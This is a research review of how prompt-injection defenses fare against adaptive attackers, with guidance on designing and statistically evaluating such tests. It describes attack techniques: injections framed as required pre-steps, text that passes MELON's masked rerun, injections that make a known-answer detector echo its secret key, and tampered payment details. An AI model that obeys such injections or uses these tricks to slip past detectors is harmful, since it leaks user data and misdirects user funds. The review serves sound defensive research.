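*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapt to them. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The defenses tested included Spotlighting (Hines and colleagues) and two that rely on something hidden from the attacker, MELON and DataSentinel.

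The study considers three levels of attacker access: the model's weights and internal states, its outputs with their probabilities, or its outputs alone. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing power because they wanted to find out whether a defense can withstand attack at all, not how much computation an attack takes.

They used four kinds of attacker:

- The **search** attack asks an LLM to write new injections based on earlier attempts. A second LLM rates the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
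- The **reinforcement-learning** attack trains the attacking model itself. The model makes five successive attempts in a session, sees the response and a score after each one, and updates its weights after groups of sessions. It also receives the methods section of the paper that describes the defense.
- **Human** attackers took part in a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.
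- A **gradient** attack uses the model's internals to choose better tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and tried this one on only one defense, which is meant to stop users from eliciting harmful content.

The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injections in simulated workplace, messaging and travel software. Each cell in the table gives the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's ready-made attack succeeded, followed by the share for the search attack.

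| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 0%, 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 23%, 95% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 0%, 84% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize the result for Spotlighting as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, on which the ready-made attack rarely worked even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and the ordinary Llama, Spotlighting made little difference even to the ready-made attack. It also didn't slow the search much. On Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 14 with Spotlighting and 13 without.

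The exception is GPT-5 Mini, where the search broke 75% of scenarios without a defense and 47% with Spotlighting. The paper's claim that defenses of this type offer no improvement over an undefended model is therefore too strong. The search ran only once per scenario and its results vary between runs, but a 28-point gap over 80 scenarios is probably not due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would also produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini.

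Competition participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting. The competition ran only one scenario both with and without this defense, and in that scenario four of six models had a higher share of successful submissions with the defense than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it, while on Grok 4, 2.7% succeeded with it and 10.9% without it. These comparisons are weak because participants could use what they learned from one version of the scenario in the other.

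### Why these attacks needed no secret

Many successful injections presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's task, such as a required check or notification. A defense that reminds the model of the user's request doesn't help much against these injections, because the action seems to serve that request. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt-based defenses and those that worked without them. Neither of their two published examples against Spotlighting imitates a delimiter.

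An attack on MELON has to work in the normal run and do nothing suspicious in the second run, which masks the user's request. On Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defense. By trying many wordings, it found injections that triggered the harmful call only when the user's real request was present. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description of MELON, the attacker soon began to write text that asked for different behavior in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

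MELON resembles the N-variant system, an older idea that Evans and colleagues discuss. An N-variant system runs two or more copies of a program on the same input and treats any difference in behavior as a possible attack. For example, one copy might use only addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. No address is valid in both, so an exploit that depends on an absolute address must fail in at least one copy, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. MELON has no such guarantee, because a single piece of text can contain instructions for both runs.

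MELON made attacks harder for people who didn't know about it. In the competition's scenario for this defense, 11.1% of submissions on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. The success rate was lower with MELON on five of the six models. Participants still found 69 successful attacks.

DataSentinel failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. The application gave a model one classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and the attacker had to make it do another, such as detecting spam, without alerting the detector. The reinforcement-learning attack reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's tasks, about the same as on an undefended model. In the published example, the injection made the original task a minor part of the new one, so the change looked like a clarification.

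However, this attacker's training score included how likely the detector was to output the secret key. Calculating that requires the key, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The published attack text doesn't contain the key, but the result alone doesn't show that someone without the key could have found the attack.

### How an injection can return a key the attacker has never seen

In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) closed that gap with an attack written by hand. They studied known-answer detection, the general method behind DataSentinel. A detector model has to repeat a random key, and a missing key counts as a sign of an injection.

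The method assumes that the model will return the key only if it has followed the defender's instruction. But the key is in the same prompt as the outside text, so an injection can tell the model to return the key if the prompt is such a test, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector then returns the key on the attacker's instruction, and the test misses the injection.

Evans and colleagues would call this a deputy attack, because the attacker gets the system to supply the secret. It also shows a limit of comparing this defense to a stack canary. An attacker can't use the bytes in a buffer overflow to tell the program to look up the canary and write it back, but can use injected text to tell a model to do something very similar.

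Choudhary and colleagues divide the detector's misses into two kinds. With probability $\epsilon_1$, the detector ignores the injection and follows the defender's instruction, so it returns the key although the text is contaminated. With probability $\epsilon_2$, it follows the injection. An ordinary injection then produces output without the key, and the detector catches it. An injection that asks for the key escapes, so the chance that the detector misses it is

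$$\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$$

DataSentinel trains its detector to be especially susceptible to injections. That lowers $\epsilon_1$ and makes ordinary attacks easier to catch, but it raises $\epsilon_2$.

To check that the attack didn't depend on one known key, Choudhary and colleagues tried it on DataSentinel's detector with 500 random seven-letter keys. The detector returned the key in 94.8% of cases. It also added a word the injection had asked for, which indicates that it was following the injection and not the defender. If all the letters are capitals, such a key has about 33 bits of entropy, so a guess would succeed about once in eight billion attempts. A longer key or a new one for every request would not have helped, because the attack didn't rely on guessing the key.

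They then tested complete attacks, this time with DataSentinel's standard key. For six of the seven injected tasks, the detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the contaminated texts. It caught 53.5% when the injected task was summarization, which was part of DataSentinel's training. In the most successful combination, the text passed the detector and then got Claude Sonnet 4 to perform the injected task correctly in 88.8% of cases. The attacker's text made up the whole input in these tests, which is easier for the attacker than hiding a few lines in a genuine document.

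The paper also says that DataSentinel's training made the detector less robust than the model it started from. The starting model missed 4.5% to 11.7% of the new attacks, compared with 46.5% to 98.7% for the trained detector. But it also flagged 79% to 100% of harmless texts as contaminated, while the trained detector flagged almost none. A detector that flags nearly everything will catch most attacks too, so the starting model's low miss rate is little evidence that it was more robust.

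Keeping the wording of the detection instruction secret might make the attack harder. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could still write text whose effect depends on whether the surrounding prompt contains a fixed answer. They did not test this. They recommend dropping the requirement that the detector follow injected instructions, and suggest examining which parts of the prompt influence its answer.

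### A cheap attacker and requests that leave the action open

The attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues had far more information and computing power than most real attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defense the agent uses, if any, and sees only how often each injection succeeded across a set of user requests. In each of six rounds per target, an LLM studies the best attempts so far, suggests why they worked or failed, and writes a new version. The tests covered 389 combinations of user task and injected task from AgentDojo's banking, messaging and travel software.

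The contrast was sharpest for PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognize injections. It scored every sentence of outside text and removed those it classified as malicious. AgentDojo's ready-made attack never succeeded against it. The next table shows the share of the 389 cases in which AutoDojo's injections succeeded. In this study, Spotlighting puts delimiters around each tool result and instructs the model not to follow commands inside them.

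| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 46.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 36.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.5% | 13.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

The choice of model mattered more than the delimiters, which changed the attack success rate by less than six percentage points on every model. PIGuard had a larger effect, although on all five models it no longer stopped every attack. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 43.9%, because it removed harmless sentences that the agent needed.

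This attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave it PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each injection had failed. It had begun to write text that got past the filter but was worse at influencing the agent.

Injections also succeeded more often when the user left more of the task unspecified. Ma and colleagues divided user tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details. In the second, the user specifies the action but leaves the agent to find details, such as an account number, in a document. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever the document says. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, injections succeeded in 17.3% of cases in the first group, 31.1% in the second and 54.2% in the third. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper gives 64% for the third group.

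The 54.2% figure is a rough estimate, based on 13 of 24 cases from only four user tasks. A second benchmark showed the same general pattern in software for code hosting and shopping. In a set of everyday tasks, however, attacks succeeded about equally often whatever the user had specified. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents followed similar steps in all of those tasks and so encountered the injections equally often.

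One of their examples shows why open requests are hard to protect. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, but an attacker has changed the payment details to the attacker's own account. Nothing in the bill reads like a command to an AI system, so PIGuard does not flag it. The agent follows the user's request and pays the attacker.

A random marker around the bill would not help either, even if it worked perfectly. The marker shows that the text came from outside, but the user already knew that and asked the agent to act on it. The agent still has no way to tell whether this particular account number is legitimate. The defenses that resisted AutoDojo best restrict where the values in a tool call may come from. One of them, CaMeL, uses ordinary program code to check the origin of each value, and at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against it on any model. However, GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3%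 of ordinary tasks with CaMeL.

### How far the results apply to random markers

Nasr et al. and Ma et al. both describe the Spotlighting they tested as delimiters, and neither group reports whether the delimiters were random. The high attack success rates against Spotlighting therefore don't measure how well datamarking works, the stronger version that also puts a mark between the words.

They are still relevant to random delimiters. The two published examples never mention the delimiter, so the attacker didn't need to know it, and randomizing it would not have stopped them. In other scenarios, the search may have copied a fixed delimiter from an earlier response, and a random one could have made a difference there.

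The study by Choudhary and colleagues, which used 500 keys, is the closest test of a fresh random secret. Its exact rate probably won't carry over to agents, because DataSentinel trains its detector to follow injections, whereas developers train agents to resist them. But any defense has the same weakness if it puts the secret in the model's context and treats the secret's appearance in the output as proof of good behavior.

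The available figures for separators and nonces that change with each request come from tests with fixed inputs (Dorzhiev and Liu) and prepared cases (Choi and colleagues). An attacker who refines the text over hundreds of queries, as in Nasr and colleagues' search, could do better than either study measured.

Random identifiers for buttons and links should resist forgery better, since program code checks them. They offer no protection if an attacker's text persuades the agent to click a genuine button, because the agent already has its correct identifier.

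## How to test a randomized defense

To find out how a randomized defense would hold up against an adaptive attacker, an evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Publish the design and keep only the random value secret.
2. State what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets.
3. Let the attacker improve the attack against many random draws, then score it on new ones.
4. Report results separately for attackers who don't guess the value, guess wrong, guess right, or hold a leaked value.
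5. Compare the defense with a fixed marker of the same form.
6. Report success by number of attempts, with confidence intervals.
7. Measure the cost to legitimate tasks.

### What the attacker should know

A defender can replace a leaked marker at once, but replacing a leaked design takes much longer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends giving the attacker in a test at least the model's architecture, its training method and query access. In the paper's own attacks, the attacker knew how a defense drew its random values, but not which values it would draw during the attack. An equivalent test of a marker would give the attacker its length, alphabet and position and the instruction that explains it, but not its current value.

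Athalye and colleagues see no point in limiting the attacker's computing power, because a defense isn't more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. But a developer can limit attempts on a live agent, so a test should state two budgets, one for practice on a copy and one for attempts on the real target. Practice can be cheap. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

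### Why the attack has to work across many draws

Research on image classifiers shows what happens when testers skip the third step. An attacker makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. To find those changes, the attacker usually computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then adjusts the image slightly in that direction and repeats. Some defenses randomly alter the image or the network before each classification, so a gradient computed for one random alteration may be wrong for the next.

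Athalye and colleagues got around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average result over all the random changes $t$ that the defense might make. The gradient of this average equals the average of the separate gradients. With $f$ as the classifier's output, the attacker can therefore estimate it from $m$ sampled changes $t_1, \dots, t_m$ to the image $x$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

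Ten draws per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of one defense, which randomly switched off neurons, to zero.

Another defense resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. This allows 12,528 combinations, or nearly 14 bits of randomness. Its designers tested an attack optimized for a small, fixed set of combinations, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. Their own attack averaged over the full range and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. One altered image worked for practically every combination, so the attacker didn't need to guess which one the defense would use.

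Later work found that many of these defenses were even weaker. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated attacks on five randomized defenses without averaging over random draws at each step. The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time, in one case with 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. When an attack takes many small steps, each step uses a new draw, so the attack averages over draws anyway.

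Gao and colleagues also proved, for a simple case, that such a defense loses its benefit as the classifier gets better at ignoring the randomness. In this case, each input is a number, centered on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the classifier uses only its sign. The defense adds random noise with an average of 1. The table applies their formulas to noise with a variance of 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5.

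| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Share of correct answers that survive an attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

In this example, noise lowers the share of inputs that the classifier gets right, with or without an attack, even though it seems to improve robustness as Gao and colleagues measure it (the third column). Restoring the lost accuracy also removes the gain in robustness. Something similar may happen with markers. A developer wants the agent to handle the user's task equally well whichever marker it draws, and an injection that ignores the marker benefits from the same consistency.

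*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test needs enough draws to estimate the defense's average output accurately, and notes that tests typically average over 10 to 30. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to include it. Some researchers relied on a checklist of warning signs, such as a one-step attack doing better than a repeated one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a defense can pass this checklist and still be weak.

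In a test of prompt markers, the application should draw a new marker for every query while the attacker is searching. The attacker should rate each candidate text by its success over a batch of draws, and the evaluator should score the final text on markers not used in the search. Shi and colleagues did the equivalent with conversations. They tried each candidate on 25 to 50 randomly chosen conversations per step, because a fixed selection led to overfitting, and measured the final success rate on 500 others.

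### Smoothing and what its proof covers

Randomized smoothing is an image defense whose protection comes with a proof. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability $p > 1/2$. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the winner stays the same for any change to the image whose total size is below

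$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It doesn't depend on the attacker being ignorant of the method, but it covers only changes smaller than $R$.

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, adapts the idea to jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to produce content its developer has forbidden. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the responses. Its guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack, namely that it stops working once enough characters in the attacker's string have changed. If the changes defeat the attack in each of $N$ copies independently with probability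 $\alpha$, and $N$ is odd, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

With 11 copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 98.8%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it is 1.2%, so voting weakens the defense if the attack survives in most copies.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that small changes break an attack, which is often true of random-looking strings but less often of attacks written in ordinary sentences. Shi and colleagues took a weak injection, randomly removed vowels and changed the case of letters, and kept the best version at each of 100 steps. Its success rate on separate conversations rose from 4% to 32%. Because they kept only the best versions, this doesn't show what an average change would do, but some attacks clearly still work after many characters are altered. They also tested a defense in which another model paraphrases all outside text,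 and one adaptive attack still succeeded 95.2% of the time. Neither experiment tested SmoothLLM, but both cast doubt on extending its guarantee to prompt injection, where the attacker can write as much ordinary text as the document allows.

### A fixed marker for comparison

An evaluator can find out what randomness contributes by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues did this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) by making each of three image defenses reuse the same random numbers for every image. Smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, was equally robust with fixed and fresh noise once it used about five copies. A second defense, which adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, did almost equally well either way.

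The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and has an image-generating model remove it. Under attack, it was 88% accurate with fresh noise and 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise. Randomness seemed to account for the 21-point difference between fixed and fresh noise, but three patterns provide less than two bits of randomness, so unpredictability probably doesn't explain the gain. Switching patterns may have disrupted the attack's gradients, and if so, a better attack might remove the gain.

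For a marker, let $r_0$ be the attack success rate without a marker, $r_K$ the rate with a marker the attacker knows, and $r_U$ the rate with a marker of the same form that the attacker doesn't know. The total benefit has two parts:

$$r_0 - r_U = (r_0 - r_K) + (r_K - r_U)$$

The part in the first brackets is the effect of the marker's form and the instruction that explains it, and the rest is the effect of secrecy. In the web page test by Choi and colleagues, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.3% of the time without a nonce in the defense, 73.3% when the attacker used the right nonce, and 0% when the attacker didn't guess. The form and instruction therefore contributed −40 points, meaning they made attacks more successful, while secrecy contributed 73.3 points. In their JSON test, secrecy contributed almost nothing. Comparing only the defended and undefended agents would have shown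 a large benefit in both tests and hidden this difference.

The full comparison needs six conditions:

| Marker | What the attacker has | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing to guess | The starting point, $r_0$ |
| Fixed | The exact marker | How well the form works without secrecy |
| New for each call | No guess in the attack text | Attacks that ignore the marker |
| New for each call | A wrong marker | The wrong-guess success rate, $p$ |
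| New for each call | The current marker, supplied by the evaluator | The success rate after a right guess, $q$ |
| New for each call | A marker from an earlier call | Whether old markers really expire |

The attacker should optimize separately for each condition, because the best attack for someone who knows the marker may be useless to someone who doesn't. All conditions should use the same tasks and the same instruction, apart from the marker.

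### How static tests mislead

Shi and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on eight defenses for Gemini 2.0. They developed the static attacks against an undefended model and the adaptive ones against the model with the defense in place. Each attack used an injected calendar entry to try to make the model pass on the user's passport number.

The attacks used three search methods. In the actor-critic attack, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements, based on how likely the target is to comply. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) needs only the target's replies, and drops weak candidates as it goes. Each table cell gives the success rate of the best static attack, then that of the best adaptive attack.

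| Defense | Actor-critic | Beam search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 18.0%, 82.4% | 13.0%, 64.8% | 75.2%, 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0%, 31.2% | 17.6%, 4.8% | 77.4%, 95.2% |
| Filter for improbable text | 65.4%, 75.0% | 97.8%, 68.0% | 99.8%, 62.4% |
| Classifier that checks outside text and the reply | 68.2%, 5.0% | 0.4%, 14.8% | 37.6%, 10.8% |
| Warning placed after the outside text | 5.8%, 8.4% | 0.2%, 0% | 1.2%, 10.8% |

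This version of Spotlighting puts control tokens throughout the outside text, so it is closer to datamarking than the delimiters Nasr and colleagues tested are. It still helped somewhat against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 96.8% to 100% of the time without a defense. But someone who tested only the static beam search would have expected a success rate of 13% instead of 64.8%. The table doesn't show whether the successful attacks copied the control tokens or ignored them.

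Adaptive attacks did at least as well as static ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight, knowing the defense seemed to make the attacker less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search a poor signal, much as randomized classifiers give misleading gradients. A real attacker could still use the attack developed without the defense, so evaluators should run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate, which for the classifier in the table is 68.2%.

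The same caution applies to Narisetty and colleagues' small test of Progent, which uses code to check an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Ready-made attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and a hand-written adaptive attack 2.6%, averaged over three runs. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that one attack template on a weak model can't show that the defense is robust.

Static tests can also exaggerate progress between models. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on earlier versions. An old collection of attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When Shi and colleagues used TAP to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, 53.6% succeeded in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario.

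Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, with 100 test cases. One defense enclosed tool results in a fixed delimiter of three quotation marks. The attacker had full access to the models and defenses, and used gradients to find strings that would make each injection work. Every defense failed in more than half of cases.

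Before these attacks, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The later rates are higher mainly because the attacks were better, so they aren't evidence that the defenses weakened the agents. The results come from a stress test of small models against a very well-informed attacker, so they are weaker evidence about an attacker who sees only a product's replies.

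### What changes after the first attempt

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how well a model attacks when it can learn from earlier failures. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an AI system handles text that an attacker can influence, such as a vendor's email or an author's reply to reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five runs for every scenario and pairing, or 945 in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

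| Rounds allowed | Runs in which Opus 4.6 failed as defender | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising after 15 rounds. (Jain and colleagues' ICML abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the last row.) They contrast sharply with the first-round rates partly because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds.

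A separate experiment shows that more attempts alone don't explain the rise. In three scenarios, attackers had 15 attempts per run. Those who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those who couldn't succeeded in none of 36. With the same attacker instructions, a defender that remembered the conversation failed in 31.5% of runs, compared with 57.4% for one that started afresh each time. A test report should therefore state what each side remembers.

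Different attackers can find different weaknesses, but the measured gain from combining them depends on what is counted. Jain and colleagues report that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. Models rarely write exactly the same text twice, so almost every extra success counts as distinct. Their results show a smaller gain in the number of scenarios broken, which stayed at seven for Opus 4.6 and rose from eight to nine for GPT-5.4 and from nine to 12 for Gemini.

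The definition of success can change the result as much as the choice of attacker. The main scoring rules counted 108 successful attacks in the 945 runs, while a broader search for forbidden strings in the output counted 152. In some of the additional cases, the output only repeated a string the attacker had supplied. An evaluator should set the definition before the test and, for an agent, base it on the tool calls the agent makes.

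Some successful attacks also fail when repeated. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful runs three times against the same model, and 67.2% of the replays succeeded. For a randomized defense, replaying each successful attack with new markers would show whether it works in general or depended on the markers drawn the first time.

### How many attempts a test needs

Randomness can help an attacker who repeats the same input. If a text works for 5% of draws and the defense makes a new draw each time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$. If the draw is fixed and the rest of the system is deterministic, repeating the text doesn't change the result. Lucas and colleagues call the attacker's advantage from repetition the "Nag Factor". In their tests, repeated attempts made randomized smoothing less robust than its fixed version. Most agents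 already vary from run to run, so a new marker may add little to this risk, but the risk is another reason to report attack success after one, ten and a hundred attempts.

Every rate also needs a confidence interval. If none of five attacks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 43% at the 95% confidence level. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of their study with 60 runs per combination instead of five, the average interval width fell from 56.8 to 18.1 percentage points.

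To plan a comparison between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation gives the number of independent attempts needed in each condition:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time when the attacker knows the marker and the evaluator wants to detect a drop to 5% when the marker is secret. Then

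$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.0475)}{0.05^2} \approx 432$$

The test needs about 432 attempts with each kind of marker, and detecting smaller differences takes far more. Dorzhiev and Liu found rates of 45% and 38% on DeepSeek with 100 runs each, but reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 770 runs each.

The evaluator should supply right and wrong guesses instead of waiting for the attacker to guess. With 84 separators and a wrong-guess success rate of 5%, the formula gives an overall success rate of only 6.1% when the attacker guesses, even if a right guess always works. Detecting that increase would take about 6,400 attempts per condition. If the evaluator supplies the right separator in one condition and a wrong one in the other, a few dozen attempts would reveal a large difference between $q$ and $p$.

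All these numbers are correct only if attempts are independent, but attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ attempts per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 12 attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 4.3, so 432 attempts become about 1,860. Using the same scenarios in both conditions can offset much of this increase, because differences in difficulty between scenarios partly cancel out.

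The intervals should also reflect this grouping. For the replayed attacks, Jain and colleagues resampled whole groups of replays that shared a source and got an interval of 58.1% to 75.8%. Treating all 186 replays as independent would have given 60.2% to 73.5%.

### The cost to legitimate tasks

Attack success rates mean little without results on harmless tasks, because a defense that blocks everything stops every attack. Shi and colleagues tested defenses on 10,000 harmless email-summary tasks with Gemini 1.5. A classifier that compared outside text with the model's reply flagged 82.1% of these tasks on Flash and 31.1% on Pro. The researchers suspect this was partly because the emails were spam. Spotlighting barely changed the quality of the summaries.

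A small test can miss a defense's harm to ordinary tasks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later text that contradicts earlier text, which reduced successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. On harmless tasks, a judging model rated 22 of 30 answers as helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. Thirty answers are too few to rule out a substantial loss of helpfulness. The paragraph could also cause mistakes on tasks the test didn't include, such as reading a document whose later pages correct an earlier error.

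An evaluator should choose harmless tasks that the particular defense is likely to disrupt. For markers, these include tasks involving documents full of brackets and code, tasks involving long tables, and requests to quote a passage exactly. Exact quotes would show whether marks between words end up in the answer. The evaluator should also repeat the tests whenever the model changes, since Shi and colleagues often found that a defense's results on Gemini 1.5 did not hold on Gemini 2.0.

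## Where address randomization kept its value

Attackers have guessed, leaked and avoided random addresses for more than twenty years, yet every major operating system still ships ASLR. One reason is that it takes little effort to adopt. Ganz and Peisert (2017), in *ASLR*, call it "turn-key", whereas many later defenses require considerable time from developers. The other reason is that it still stops attackers who get few attempts and can't read the program's memory.

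### One attempt per machine

ASLR helps most when an attacker sends the same exploit to many machines and gets one attempt at each. Its benefit depends on its entropy, which Ganz and Peisert measured on six systems. On each, they ran a small server they had written with a deliberate buffer overflow, located the same function more than 700 times, and recorded which bits of its address changed. The last column of the table shows a million divided by the number of possible addresses, for an exploit that needs to guess one address.

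| System | Bits that changed | Expected break-ins from one attempt on each of a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Debian | 28 | 0.004 |
| 64-bit HardenedBSD | 25 | 0.03 |
| 32-bit Debian | 20 | 1 |
| 64-bit OpenBSD | 15 | 31 |
| 32-bit OpenBSD | 15 | 31 |
| 32-bit HardenedBSD | 8 | 3,906 |

Even eight bits of entropy would stop more than 99% of the attempts. A 64-bit processor helps only if the operating system uses the larger address space, and in 2017 OpenBSD's 64-bit version did no better than its 32-bit version. Counting the bits that change can overstate the entropy. On 32-bit OpenBSD, three of the 15 bits that changed took only five of their eight possible combinations.

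A worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, has the same chance of success on every attempt. With $n$ random bits, an infected machine needs $2^n$ attempts on average to infect another. At the speed of the 2004 attack on Apache, that takes about seven minutes for 16 bits and three weeks for 28. The 28-bit search would also cause hundreds of millions of crashes, so somebody would probably notice the worm before it spread far.

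### Evidence from real systems

It is hard to tell from real-world attacks how much ASLR contributes, because systems ship it together with stack canaries and non-executable memory, and exploits that nobody managed to write leave no record. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a 2025 account of a new iPhone defense, reports that the only system-level attacks Apple observes on iPhones come from commercial spyware, which costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. This suggests that the defenses as a whole have made attacks expensive, but it is only indirect evidence about ASLR, which is one of many protections on the iPhone. Apple is also describing its own product.

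Two operating system kernels provide a closer comparison. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 17-year-old buffer overflow in FreeBSD's network file server. The model then wrote, without human help, an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the machine. FreeBSD did not randomize its kernel's address, so the exploit could use fixed addresses and did not need a leak to find them. The compiler had also left out the canary that might have caught the overflow.

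The Linux kernel does randomize its address. Mythos Preview found memory bugs there that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layered defenses in general. The bugs were different too, so the comparison can't show how much randomization contributed.

The FreeBSD attack did require guessing one value. Each request needed an identifier based on the server's ID and boot time, and this identifier had about four billion possible values. But anyone could get the ID and approximate boot time from the server, which left only a few values to try. A prompt marker hashed from the time alone has the same weakness.

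### The conditions ASLR needs

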